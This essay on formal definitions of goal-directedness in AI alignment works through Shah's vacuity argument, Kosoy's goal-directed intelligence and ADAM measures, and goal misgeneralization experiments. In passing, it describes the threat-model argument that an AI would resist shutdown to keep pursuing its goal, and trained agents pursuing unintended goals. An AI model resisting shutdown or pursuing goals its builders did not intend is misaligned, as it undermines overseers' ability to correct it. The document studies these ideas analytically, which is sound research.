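# Goal-directedness defined as "there is some goal": how to fix the goal and assess generalisation

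## Goals, policies and the problem of fitting a goal to any behaviour

People call a system goal-directed when its behaviour looks aimed at something, such as winning for a chess program, surviving the winter for a squirrel, or perhaps even keeping a room at twenty degrees for a thermostat. This property matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a common argument for the danger of advanced AI starts from it. The argument is that a very capable system will make long-term plans for a goal slightly different from the one its builders meant, and will end up working against them. Anyone who makes this argument needs a way to tell which systems have goals. Several researchers have proposed definitions that count a system as goal-directed when there is some goal that its behaviour serves well. This condition is very easy to meet, so much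 of the literature is about how to keep it from applying to every system.

### Two levers

A small game is enough to define the terms. A player has two levers and makes ten pulls. In world A, the left lever pays one coin per pull and the right lever pays nothing. In world B, the payoffs are reversed. The player does not know which world is real, and each has probability 1/2.

A *history* is the record of the player's actions and the observations that followed, such as "left, coin, left, coin". A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for every history. The policy "stay-left" always pulls left. The policy "try-and-switch" pulls left once and changes lever if that pull pays nothing. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history. Worlds A and B are simple environments in which nothing happens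 by chance. Stay-left earns 10 coins in world A and 0 in world B. Try-and-switch earns 10 in world A and 9 in world B, where its first pull pays nothing.

Because a policy must specify an action "for every history", stay-left must specify one even for histories that begin with a right pull, which it never makes. Each pull adds one of two actions and one of two observations, so there are 349,525 histories after which a player with pulls left has to choose. A policy without randomness is a table with that many entries. Nearly all such tables have no pattern, but stay-left and try-and-switch are rare exceptions that can each be described in a sentence. *Description complexity*, written K, measures this difference. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. For most of the tables, no program is much shorter than the table itself, because there are far fewer short programs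 than tables.

A *utility function* U scores whole histories. The usual choice is a sum of rewards, one per step, often with a discount:

U = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a coin from the third pull counts for 0.81 of a coin from the first. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a run that never ends, where a coin at every pull is worth 10 in total. The lever game has only ten pulls, so it needs no discounting, and utility can be the number of coins. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, think that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) quotes this view as the "reward hypothesis". In general, though, a utility function may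 give any score to any history, whether or not the score comes from sensible rewards.

A *prior*, written ζ, is a weighting over possible environments, held before any observation. In the lever game it gives 1/2 to each world. The *expected utility* of a policy π is the average utility it obtains, weighted by the prior and by whatever chance there is inside each environment μ:

E_ζπ[U] = Σ_μ ζ(μ) · E_μπ[U]

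The last two terms are phrases from logic, "there exists" and "for all", and their order matters. For all worlds in the game, there exists a policy that earns ten coins, since stay-left does so in world A and always pulling right does so in world B. If the phrases are swapped, the sentence says that there exists a policy that earns ten coins in all worlds, which is false. No policy is guaranteed to do that, because the player makes the first pull without knowing which world it is, and the lever that pays in one world pays nothing in the other. Proving a "there exists" statement takes only a single instance that makes it true, called a *witness*. There are often several quite different witnesses, and asserting only that one exists does not specify which.

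### Predicting a system from its goal

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One reads the rules and the board and runs minimax, an algorithm that searches possible continuations for the move that gives the best outcome against the opponent's best replies. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays optimally, but the table player keeps making the same moves and will lose to almost anyone. Most people would say that only the minimax player was trying to win.

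Whether the players have the same policy depends on what a history includes. If histories contain only moves, the players share one policy, and no definition based only on policies can distinguish them. If an announcement of new rules counts as an observation, the players have different policies that agree on every history without such an announcement. The example also depends on how the goal is interpreted. A player who valued three in a row for its own sake would lose badly under the reversed rules but would be no less goal-directed.

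Shah uses the example to characterise a goal-directed agent as one for which there is some goal such that one can predict the agent's behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves the goal. Arguments about AI risk rely on such predictions. One is that an AI system would resist being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee when it is off. This prediction concerns a situation the system may never have met, and it rests entirely on the supposed goal.

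The idea has an older root in *The Intentional Stance*, where the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways to predict what a thing will do. One can calculate from its physics, reason from its design, as an engineer does who treats a circuit as a set of logic gates, or take the intentional stance, which means crediting it with beliefs and desires and asking what a rational holder of those would do. Dennett suggested that the intentional stance is justified when it makes predictions better or easier, whatever happens inside the thing. By this test, even a thermostat may qualify. The stance works best for something like a strong chess player, whose moves a beginner cannot predict but who will almost certainly beat that beginner.

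Shah is less comfortable with this than Dennett. He observes that people use "it is pursuing a goal" as the default model for anything clever that they do not understand, and drop the model once they learn how the thing works. So a successful goal-based description might reflect a fact about the system or only the observer's ignorance. If it reflects only ignorance, there is little reason to trust it in extreme situations, which are the ones that the arguments about risk concern.

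### Any behaviour is optimal for something

Defining "pursues some goal" as "maximises the expectation of some utility function" excludes no policy, as Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows with a short proof. For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h and 0 otherwise, and let total utility be the sum of these scores over the run. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently gets a lower total, so the original policy is optimal.

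For stay-left, the recipe gives a utility function that awards one point for every left pull and ignores the coins, so stay-left scores ten out of ten in both worlds. For try-and-switch, it gives one that awards a point for every pull that agrees with try-and-switch. The recipe works just as well on a table that someone filled in by tossing a coin 349,525 times.

Awarding a point for each action that matches the policy does not always make the policy optimal. If an action can prolong the run, a player might give up one point now to collect several later. Withholding all points from the first deviation onwards prevents this. For a policy that acts at random, one can award the point for every action the policy might take. The policy is then still optimal, though many others tie with it. Some goal therefore fits the policy in both cases, so the phrase "there is some goal" still rules out no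 behaviour.

Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table. Each maximises a utility function, but none has a goal in any sense that should cause concern. Shah was challenging an inference from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that anyone whose choices between lotteries obey a few axioms chooses as if to maximise the expectation of some utility function. The inference is that a superintelligent system, which would surely be coherent, must have a goal and pursue it. But the twitching robot also chooses as if to maximise expected utility. In a world without chance, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to. The remaining requirement is that choices be transitive (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z), and choices among complete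 histories satisfy it trivially.

Whether a behaviour counts as optimal depends heavily on what the utility function may take into account. Suppose utility depends only on the number of coins at the end, and more coins are better. A player who starts on the left and changes lever whenever one pays earns 1 coin in world A and 0 in world B. Try-and-switch earns more in both worlds, so no prior over them makes this player's behaviour optimal. If utility may depend on the whole history, some utility function makes the same behaviour optimal. Restricting utility to end results also has a drawback. As Shah notes, people care about things that the state of the world at a single moment doesn't capture.

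Critics of the argument have mostly disputed its relevance rather than its proof. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace restates the point with the example of a creature that flops around, possibly in pursuit of an exact history of its own flopping. She then objects that the argument is only about logical implication, when what matters is probability. Coherence might make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling anything else out. Others answer that developers train systems by grading outcomes, and that such training would weed out a preference for particular sequences of movements. Shah had already conceded something close to this. He agreed that nobody would build an intelligent twitching robot, but remarked that this is an empirical fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about coherence. The concession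 makes no difference to a definition of goal-directedness, because a definition that every policy satisfies cannot help anyone decide whether a particular system has a goal.

### Counting only simple goals

The obvious response is to restrict what counts as a goal. Shah had already done this informally, saying that "human well-being" should count but "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not. He admitted not knowing how to draw the line in theory. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposed the criterion that a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it.

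Efficiency can mean less time and effort. Anyone could in principle predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what a good move would be. Efficiency can also mean a shorter description. Fernandez imagines sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One such program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch and picks the one that maximises a utility function made to fit the robot's behaviour. The second program is much longer but predicts nothing more.

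The made-to-measure goals fail this test because they don't give a shorter description of the policy. One can recover the policy from the utility function in the vacuity argument by taking the action that scores 1 after each history, and one can write down the utility function from the policy just as easily. A program for either becomes a program for the other by adding a few fixed lines, so the two have the same description complexity up to a small constant. In chess, by contrast, the rules, the aim of winning and a search procedure fit into a modest program, while nobody could write out the table of moves that the program generates.

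Fernandez acknowledges the weakness that program length depends on the programming language. By a standard result, switching languages changes every length by at most an additive constant, but that constant matters much more for small objects than for large ones. Try-and-switch is a one-line rule, and the goal of collecting coins, together with a prior over two worlds and a procedure for planning, is hardly shorter. For descriptions this short, the choice of language could determine which is shorter.

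Shah replied that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but this is no reason for them to worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to defining efficiency by time and effort, which depend on who is predicting, but not to defining it by program length, which doesn't depend on what the owner knows about laptops. Another commenter made the more practical objection that finding out whether a goal gives the best prediction of a system requires working out what the system does and comparing that with a range of possible maximisers. Someone who can already do that could answer the questions they care about, such as whether the system will deceive them, without the definition.

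The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Nobody in the debate claims that every utility function is a goal. Shah himself expected that a system which maximises an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because only a fairly simple function can be represented explicitly. The open problem is how to define "simple" precisely enough to calculate with.

### The five tests of the 2021 review

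In January 2021, Adam Shimi and co-authors published a literature review on goal-directedness. They collected earlier writers' assumptions about the concept and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition.

1. Goals cannot be the set of all utility functions. They must form a narrower class, or be something else altogether, such as aims framed in the system's own concepts.
2. The definition should come with a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed the system, the more that explanation should gain over a mechanical one in accuracy or economy.
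3. Generalisation, in the sense of adapting behaviour to changes in the environment, should increase with goal-directedness.
4. The stretch of time over which the system considers consequences should increase as well.
5. Efficiency in reaching the goal should increase too, but the ability to reach it at all matters only up to a minimum. A bad chess player is trying to win just as a good one is.

The test about the class of goals exists only because of the vacuity argument, and the test about explanation clearly shows Dennett's influence. Concern with distant consequences is found mainly among writers on AI risk; psychologists and Dennett would call a short-sighted system goal-directed. Shimi and co-authors found unusual agreement on generalisation. They could find no one who denied that goal-directedness brings some generalisation, at least in a system with some competence. Psychologists,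 for example, have long contrasted goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible but takes effort, with habit, which takes little effort but fails when circumstances change.

The reviewers collected intuitions without endorsing them. Some readers disliked the method for that reason and would have preferred to look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk sound, and to drop the arguments if there is none. The reviewers answered that proving no such definition exists would be extremely hard, and that making the common intuitions precise was a more workable place to start.

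One proposal they then checked against the tests was Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence (2020). It treats a goal as a utility function together with a prior, and scores a policy by how complex every equally good policy must be compared with some goal. Because the definition requires only that some goal exists, they wrote, "a discussion of generalization requires fixing the goal". Once the goal is fixed, generalisation in an online setting, where a system acts, learns and collects its score in one continuing run, means something like minimising regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the environment at hand. They added that minimising regret translates into maximising expected utility.

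## What the definition says, quantifier by quantifier

Kosoy wanted to know how far a purely behaviourist view of goals can go. Given only a policy, without its code or its builders' intentions, can we tell whether it pursues a goal, and which one? She reached her definition by discarding simpler ones, and the final formula is easier to understand after seeing what was wrong with them.

### From optimality to a gap in complexity

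The simplest definition calls a policy goal-directed when it is optimal for some prior and some utility function. Every policy satisfies this definition, because, as Shah shows, a utility function can be tailored to any policy. Kosoy points out that contriving the prior has the same effect. Let utility be the number of coins, and take a prior under which pulling the right lever once permanently stops all payments. Stay-left is then optimal even though the utility function is sensible, because the prior is absurd. So a definition has to restrict both parts of the goal, the prior and the utility function.

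The next idea is to allow only priors and utility functions with short descriptions. Which ones fit under a fixed limit, such as 100 bits, would depend on the programming language. Kosoy therefore looked for a comparison between quantities that can grow without bound, so that the additive constant between languages stops mattering. The natural candidate is to require that the policy be far more complex than its goal. Stating the goal would then be an efficient way to describe a great deal of behaviour, as Dennett's intentional stance requires.

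No optimal policy seems able to meet this requirement, because the words "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describe it in only K(U) + K(ζ) bits plus a constant. Kosoy first concluded that she had to count computing time as well as program length. She later noticed that this wasn't necessary, because the description gives a program only if a computer can carry it out, and for some priors no computer can, since the prior itself is uncomputable. She kept both an unbounded version, which counts only program length, and a bounded version that also counts computing time.

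### The unbounded definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence at least g, for a positive number g, if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′:

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

The condition after "if" picks out the policies π′ whose expected utility for this goal is at least as high as π's. K(π′) and K(U) are the description complexities of such a policy and the utility function.

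The remaining term is the price of the prior. Here ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, named after Ray Solomonoff. It covers every environment that a program can simulate, and the weight of an environment halves with every extra bit of program it needs, so one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities q fits another set p:

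D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x))

Take p to be the even prior of the lever game, with 1/2 on each world. If q gives world A a weight of only 1/1024, the divergence is about 4 bits. If q gives world A no weight at all, the divergence is infinite. (A prior over environments makes the same predictions as one averaged environment, and there are many ways to split that average into hypotheses. Kosoy takes the split that gives the smallest divergence.)

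Kosoy's formula replaces p with the Solomonoff prior. A prior that rules out something a program could simulate therefore gets an infinite penalty, and no computable policy can earn a score with it. In this sense, the penalty term excludes dogmatic priors, such as certainty that the right lever stops all payments.

The rule also excludes the even prior of the lever game, because that prior gives no weight to a world where both levers pay. It excludes every computable prior. Given such a prior, one can write a program for an environment that always produces whichever observation the prior makes least likely. The prior's probability for the resulting history falls by at least half at each step, while the Solomonoff prior gives this environment a fixed positive weight. Only uncomputable priors are left, so "the optimal policy for U and ζ" no longer works as a program.

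But an ordinary prior is easy to repair. If the two lever worlds share 1023/1024 of the weight and the remaining 1/1024 is spread as in the Solomonoff prior, the divergence is at most log₂ 1024 = 10 bits.

### There exists a goal, for all policies

Shimi and co-authors shorten the definition to ∃A, ∀π′: B ⟹ C. A is the goal, the pair (ζ, U). B is the condition that π′ does at least as well as π on that goal. C is the condition that π′ is at least g bits more complex than the goal.

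Because the definition uses "there exists", showing that a policy scores at least 300 takes only one suitable goal. Showing that it scores less than 300 is harder, because that means ruling out every goal. It helps that a policy's score can never exceed its own complexity, because every policy does at least as well as itself, so π is always among the policies π′ that the inequality has to cover. Try-and-switch is a one-line rule, so no choice of goal will give it a high score.

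"For all" has the opposite effect. It covers every policy that does as well as π, including those nobody has thought of, so one short program that does as well is enough to lower the score for that goal. We usually can't show that no such program exists, because no procedure computes K in general. For a chosen goal, it is therefore much easier to find an upper limit on the score than a lower one. Policies that do worse than π don't count, so a program that does nothing, though very short, doesn't lower the score of a good chess player.

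The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did in the lever game. Suppose the definition fixed the rival policy first and let the goal depend on it. For almost any rival, one could choose the goal "do what π does", at which the rival does worse, so C would never apply. Only π itself would be left to check, and every policy's score would be roughly the length of its own description in bits. The table filled in by coin tosses would then have one of the highest scores.

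### An invented example in bits

In this example with made-up numbers, a program plays a board game well. The utility function "win the game" takes 40 bits, and a suitable prior over opponents has a divergence of 60 bits. The program is 400 bits long, and no shorter program does as well by this standard. Every policy that does as well therefore has a complexity of at least 400 = 60 + 40 + 300, so winning is a witness for a score of 300.

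| Goal | K(U) | Divergence | Shortest program that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the game | 40 | 60 | 400 | 300 |
| Win the game, after someone finds a shorter program | 40 | 60 | 250 | 150 |
| Do what π does | about 400 | 0 | 400 | about 0 |

The contrived goal in the last row is as complex as the policy it copies. Its prior adds no complexity, because following a script requires no particular beliefs and the Solomonoff prior will do. The goal still exists and π is still optimal for it, but it contributes nothing to the score.

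Now suppose the program also has 50 bits of quirks that don't affect its results, such as playing certain openings more often. Its complexity rises to 450 bits, but a 400-bit program without these quirks performs just as well, so the score from winning remains 300.

### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal doubted that a policy could ever be much more complex than its reward function. A reward function tailored to a policy is just the policy with a few lines of code around it. Any policy is therefore an optimiser if those few extra lines are allowed, and the commenter asked whether Kosoy meant to separate goal-directed policies from others by such a small difference.

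Kosoy answered that by her standard the overhead is very large. The wrapped reward function is about as complex as the policy, which gives a score near zero. A high score needs a reward function far simpler than the policy, so the overhead has to be "substantially negative". The commenter objected that one can recover the policy from its reward function, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the wrapped reward function but said it need not hold for others.

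Her reply is correct but incomplete. The definition requires only one good witness, so a useless one does no harm. One can read the policy directly from a wrapped reward function, whereas getting a winning policy from the rules of chess requires a search. But a search procedure can also be a short program, and it isn't obvious how many bits the search adds. A more serious objection, made in response to the 2023 version, starts from this point.

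### Hiding the policy in the prior

Kosoy also claims that nobody can cheat by encoding the policy into the prior. The formula as written does not seem to support this, because the divergence penalises a prior for what it omits but not for what it adds. A calculation shows the problem.

Suppose someone chose every action of a policy by tossing a coin, and an environment pays one coin per step as long as the player follows those tosses and nothing after the first departure. This environment gets 1023/1024 of the weight, and the rest is spread as in the Solomonoff prior. The divergence is then at most 10 bits, however many tosses the environment contains. Utility is the discounted number of coins, with γ = 0.999, scaled to a maximum of 1.

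A rival policy that departs from the tosses after t steps loses about 0.999^t, and it can gain at most 1/1024 across all the other environments combined. It can therefore do as well only if 0.999^t is below about 1/1024, which means copying roughly the first 6,900 tosses. That takes about 6,900 bits, while specifying the goal takes perhaps 50. So the coin-tossing policy scores more than 6,800, even though it has nothing that anyone would recognise as a goal.

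This seems to be a fault in how the formula treats priors rather than in the idea behind it. Kosoy's 2023 version treats them differently and does not have the same gap.

### Counting computation as well as length

The bounded version replaces K with a broader measure of complexity, C. It treats a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states. At each step a circuit takes the current state and the latest observation and produces the next state and an action, and a program writes out that circuit. C combines five costs:

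- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time
- the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is greater, which stands for memory
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs for this

For a trained system, the resources the circuit uses correspond to those used in running the system, and the resources used to write the circuit correspond to those used in training. C is a weighted sum of these resources, with program length given a weight of 1. Times enter as logarithms, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as writing the n bits into the program.

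For example, suppose a safe opens only to a 40-bit code, which is the one number that satisfies a short formula. Checking a number against the formula is quick, but the only known way to find the code is to try every number. The goal of opening the safe takes few bits to state. A policy that opens it at the first attempt must either store the code, which takes 40 bits of program, or search up to 2⁴⁰ candidates, and log₂ 2⁴⁰ is also 40. If C weights program length and the logarithm of time equally, it is about 40 either way. K counts only the length of the search program, which may be very short.

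The bounded definition has the same form as the unbounded one, with C(π′) and C(U) in place of K(π′) and K(U), and with a version of ζ₀ that weights environments by 2 to the power −C. When a reader asked whether C(U) was a misprint for K(U), Kosoy explained that C(U) was intended, because a utility function also has to be computed. A program for one supplies the discount factor, a circuit that records actions and observations, and another that turns the record into a reward, all of which count towards C(U). The gap between C(π′) and C(U) can still be large, because finding the best behaviour often takes far more computation than sampling the environment or scoring what happened.

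Kosoy expects scores to be fairly stable when the penalties on computation change. Raising the penalties should lower a score by no more than a constant. Informally, she says that an agent that is very smart when computation is lightly penalised is still very smart when it is heavily penalised.

### Infinite scores and the choice of machine

Kosoy calls a policy π *perfectly goal-directed* when g = +∞. In the unbounded version, this means that for some goal, no computable policy obtains as much expected utility as π. π must then be optimal for that goal, because if a better policy existed, some computable policy would come close enough to it to beat π. The same argument applies in the bounded version, with finite machines in place of computable policies.

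A policy that is perfectly goal-directed in the unbounded sense has an infinite score. It must be uncomputable, because a computable policy's score can exceed the length of its program by at most a constant. This mathematical ideal is useful mainly for proving theorems.

Kosoy also claims that changing the *universal machine*, the idealised computer used to measure program length, alters g by at most a constant. Whether a score is infinite does not depend on the machine, but the size of a finite score does. If two reasonable machines disagree by 200 bits, a score of 300 in the board game example means little, while a score of a million would still be high on either machine.

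She contrasts this with an older measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, start from definitions that experts have given of human intelligence and distil them into "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The usual formula for their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

where V_μ(π) is the expected total reward that policy π collects in environment μ, and simple environments count for more. The reward is part of the environment. The measure takes each environment's goal as given and adds up how well the policy does, so it contains no search for a goal that would fit the policy.

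A chess program that plays brilliantly to lose illustrates the difference. It earns almost nothing in an environment that rewards winning, which lowers its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Kosoy's definition can still give it a high score, because "lose at chess" takes about as many bits to state as "win at chess". Legg and Hutter's measure would suit someone who wants to know whether a system is good at the tasks it receives. Kosoy's is closer to what the argument about AI risk needs, since that argument is about systems that competently pursue a goal nobody assigned.

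Kosoy objects that the older measure depends on the machine. The policy that maximises it is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. On an odd enough machine, the shortest programs might describe environments in which every action but one leads to an inescapable hell. AIXI would then repeat the safe action for ever, and the measure would rank this behaviour as the most intelligent possible. Kosoy's definition allows a different prior when the machine's default one is peculiar, with a penalty for the difference.

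### Optimisation power

Fixing U and ζ removes the search for a goal and leaves a quantity close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called *optimisation power*. It is found by ranking all possible outcomes by preference and calculating the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The power in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction, so a fraction of 1/1024 gives 10 bits.

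Kosoy's score treats the policy as the outcome and weights policies by their simplicity instead of counting them equally. In the board game example, the shortest program that does as well as π is 400 bits long, so it contributes 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ to the total weight of policies at least as good as π. If longer programs add little, the optimisation power is about 400 bits. Subtracting the goal's 100 bits gives 300 again.

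The subtraction makes it safe to search for a goal. Without it, the coin-tossing policy would have enormous optimisation power with respect to the goal "do what this policy does", because almost no other policy achieves that.

### The 2023 restatement

Kosoy returned to the definition in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, a survey of her research programme, and renamed it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It assigns a policy the number

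g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ with E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], and ζ is now ζ_M, the Solomonoff prior of a universal machine M. "Sup", short for supremum, means the least upper bound, which is the largest value if there is one. The supremum over U and M replaces "there exists a goal", and the minimum over π′ replaces "for all policies". The utility function must be computable and gives every infinite history a value between 0 and 1.

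The main change is to the prior. In 2020 ζ could be any prior, with a penalty for its divergence from ζ₀. Now one chooses a machine, and the machine determines the prior by giving more weight to environments with shorter programs on it. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program, on a fixed reference machine, that produces both the utility function U and the chosen machine M. To make the coin-tossing environment likely, one has to build the tosses into M. The tosses then add about as many bits to K(U, M) as they add to the policies that copy them, and the score of more than 6,800 disappears.

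Kosoy lists a few properties that are easy to check. AIXI has an infinite score. The score of a computable policy is at most about K(π), so one can think of the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. In the board game example with mannerisms, that would be 300 of the 450 bits. There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores for which nearly all the bits contribute. Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant.

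She says she knows little else about the measure. A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states scores at most on the order of n log n, since that many bits are enough to describe the machine. Whether any such policy comes near this limit is an open problem. She conjectures that a random process is unlikely to produce a high score or, more exactly, that the average score of the policies a process generates is at most about the complexity of the process. If this is true, the measure separates agency from mere complexity, because most random policies are very complex.

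She also considers variants that use optimisation power directly, replacing the shortest program that does as well with the probability that a randomly chosen program does as well. The two measures would differ if many long programs could together outweigh the shortest one. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* leaves open whether the variants agree with the main definition up to a constant.

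### Short programs that optimise

A commenter on the 2023 survey raised the most damaging objection to the unbounded measure, which is that a program can explicitly search for the best action and still be very short, so it may get a low score however well it pursues its goal.

The argument takes a utility function Û and a computable approximation to AIXI that maximises it. Increasing a parameter n makes the search more thorough and the approximation better. The program has three parts: a general planning procedure of constant length c, the utility function, and the number n. Its complexity is therefore about c + K(Û) + K(n).

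Some very large numbers have short descriptions. The Ackermann function A(k, k) grows so fast that A(4, 4) is already far too large to write out, but given the function, describing A(k, k) takes only about log k bits. With n = A(k, k), the planner searches extremely thoroughly, yet its complexity is still only about c + K(Û) + log k.

The commenter then bounds the score using the goal Ū that gives the highest value. If Ū is not much simpler than Û, the planner's complexity exceeds Ū's by at most about 2c + log k bits. If Ū is much simpler, one can build a second planner with the same n that aims at Ū directly. This planner presumably serves Ū at least as well as the first, so it counts as a rival, and its complexity exceeds Ū's by only about c + log k bits.

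Either way, the limit on the score barely rises as the search improves. Going from k = 10 to k = 1,000 raises it by fewer than seven bits, although the amount of search grows beyond anything physically possible. The commenter described the argument as heuristic. The argument keeps the machine fixed and assumes without proof that a planner aimed at Ū serves Ū at least as well as one aimed at another goal. That assumption looks plausible for most goals, and an agency measure that depended on exceptions to it would not be very satisfying.

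Kosoy accepted the point and said she was well aware of it. She expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model, and a realistic one to use a complexity measure that counts computation, such as C. This would deal with the planner, because even the logarithm of its running time is astronomically large. C therefore assigns it an enormous complexity, and counts a similar search against any rival that doesn't have a shortcut. C also gives a better answer to the wrapper objection, because it counts the work of turning a goal into behaviour even when a short program can do it.

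A realistic version would also need what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior, one that covers a very wide range of environments but still allows feasible computation. Finding one is an unsolved problem in her programme. In the meantime, a low unbounded score is poor evidence that a planning program has no goal, because the score may be low only because someone wrote the planner compactly.

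## Fixing the goal before testing generalisation

A high score under Kosoy's definition establishes only that a suitable goal exists. Someone relying on the system usually wants to know whether it generalises, meaning whether it will keep doing well in an environment where nobody has observed it yet. Answering that requires a standard for doing well, and the definition doesn't specify one.

### The levers scored twice

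Suppose an assessor has watched stay-left and try-and-switch in world A, where the left lever pays. Both pulled left ten times and collected ten coins, so she can't tell them apart. She then moves them to world B, where only the right lever pays, and counts coins and left pulls.

| Policy | Coins in A | Coins in B | Left pulls in A | Left pulls in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
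| Try-and-switch | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

If the goal is coins, try-and-switch generalises almost perfectly and stay-left fails completely, but if the goal is left pulls, stay-left generalises perfectly and try-and-switch does badly. Both goals take only a few words to state, so a preference for simple goals gives little reason to choose between them. Watching the players for longer won't help either, because repeating either world would give the same numbers. The assessor therefore has to choose which goal to score the players against.

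The *generalisation gap*, a standard formula in machine learning, has the same dependence, because calculating it requires first choosing a loss, a number for how badly the model did. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap as the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. If the loss is missed coins, the gap between A and B is 10 for stay-left and 1 for try-and-switch. If the loss is missed left pulls, the gap is 0 for stay-left and 9 for try-and-switch.

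A small gap isn't enough, because a model at chance level in both training and testing has a gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues point out. A player who picks a lever at random for every pull can expect five coins and five left pulls in either world, so this player has no gap on either goal but is good at neither. The survey also describes improving generalisation without further assumptions as "inherently underspecified", because a change that helps in some environments may do harm in others. This concerns unspecified environments, but in the lever example an unspecified goal causes trouble even when everyone agrees on the environments.

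The same thing happens with trained systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before. The agent generalised badly if its goal was to get the coin, but well if its goal was to reach the end.

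In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this a failure only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Every target in the training mazes was both yellow and a line, so training the agent did not require anyone to decide whether it was meant to seek lines or yellow objects.

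### One goal for all environments, or a goal for each

Two claims about a system sound alike:

- There is one goal that the system serves well in every environment (∃ goal, ∀ environment).
- In every environment there is some goal that the system serves well (∀ environment, ∃ goal).

If one goal fits everywhere, then some goal fits in each place, but the converse is false. Suppose an assessor assumes that lever players want either to collect coins or to avoid them. Stay-left looks like a perfect coin collector in world A and a perfect coin avoider in world B, so some coin goal fits in each world but neither fits in both. Knowing that some coin goal fits in each world also doesn't help her predict what stay-left will do in a third world, since collecting every coin and avoiding every coin would both count as a fit.

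Economists have argued over a claim with similarly little content. In *Rational fools*, Amartya Sen criticises "definitional egoism", which is sometimes called rational choice, and observes that it involves only internal consistency. If whatever a person chooses counts as serving her own interests, then keeping her money and giving it away are both selfish.

The claim needs to limit which goals are allowed, as well as put the goal first in the sentence. Without that limit, the goal "do what this policy does" fits stay-left everywhere. Kosoy's definition puts the goal first and penalises complex goals, but anyone assessing goal-directedness informally has to impose both conditions themselves.

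An assessor can easily stop fixing the goal before testing without noticing. Suppose she watches a player in world A and concludes that it wants coins. In world B it keeps pulling the lever on the left and earns nothing, so she decides that it wanted to pull left all along. Then somebody swaps the two levers, and the player reaches to the right for the one with the red handle. Now she says that it always wanted the red lever. Each new goal fits everything observed so far, so each time she reports that the player has pursued a single goal throughout. But she has made two wrong predictions and recorded neither. A flexible enough assessor can find a goal that fits any number of environments already seen, but that goal may not fit the next one.

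Researchers can revise the goal they attribute to a system, but the environment that prompted the revision does not count as a test that the new goal has passed.

Published goal descriptions can also be adjusted to fit behaviour already observed. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". The quoted words seem to have been added to make the goal fit what the agent did. This didn't matter for the researchers' purpose, which was to show that training on the right reward doesn't guarantee the right goal. They say a plausible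 alternative goal is enough to show that. It would matter to someone using the description to predict what the agent does next.

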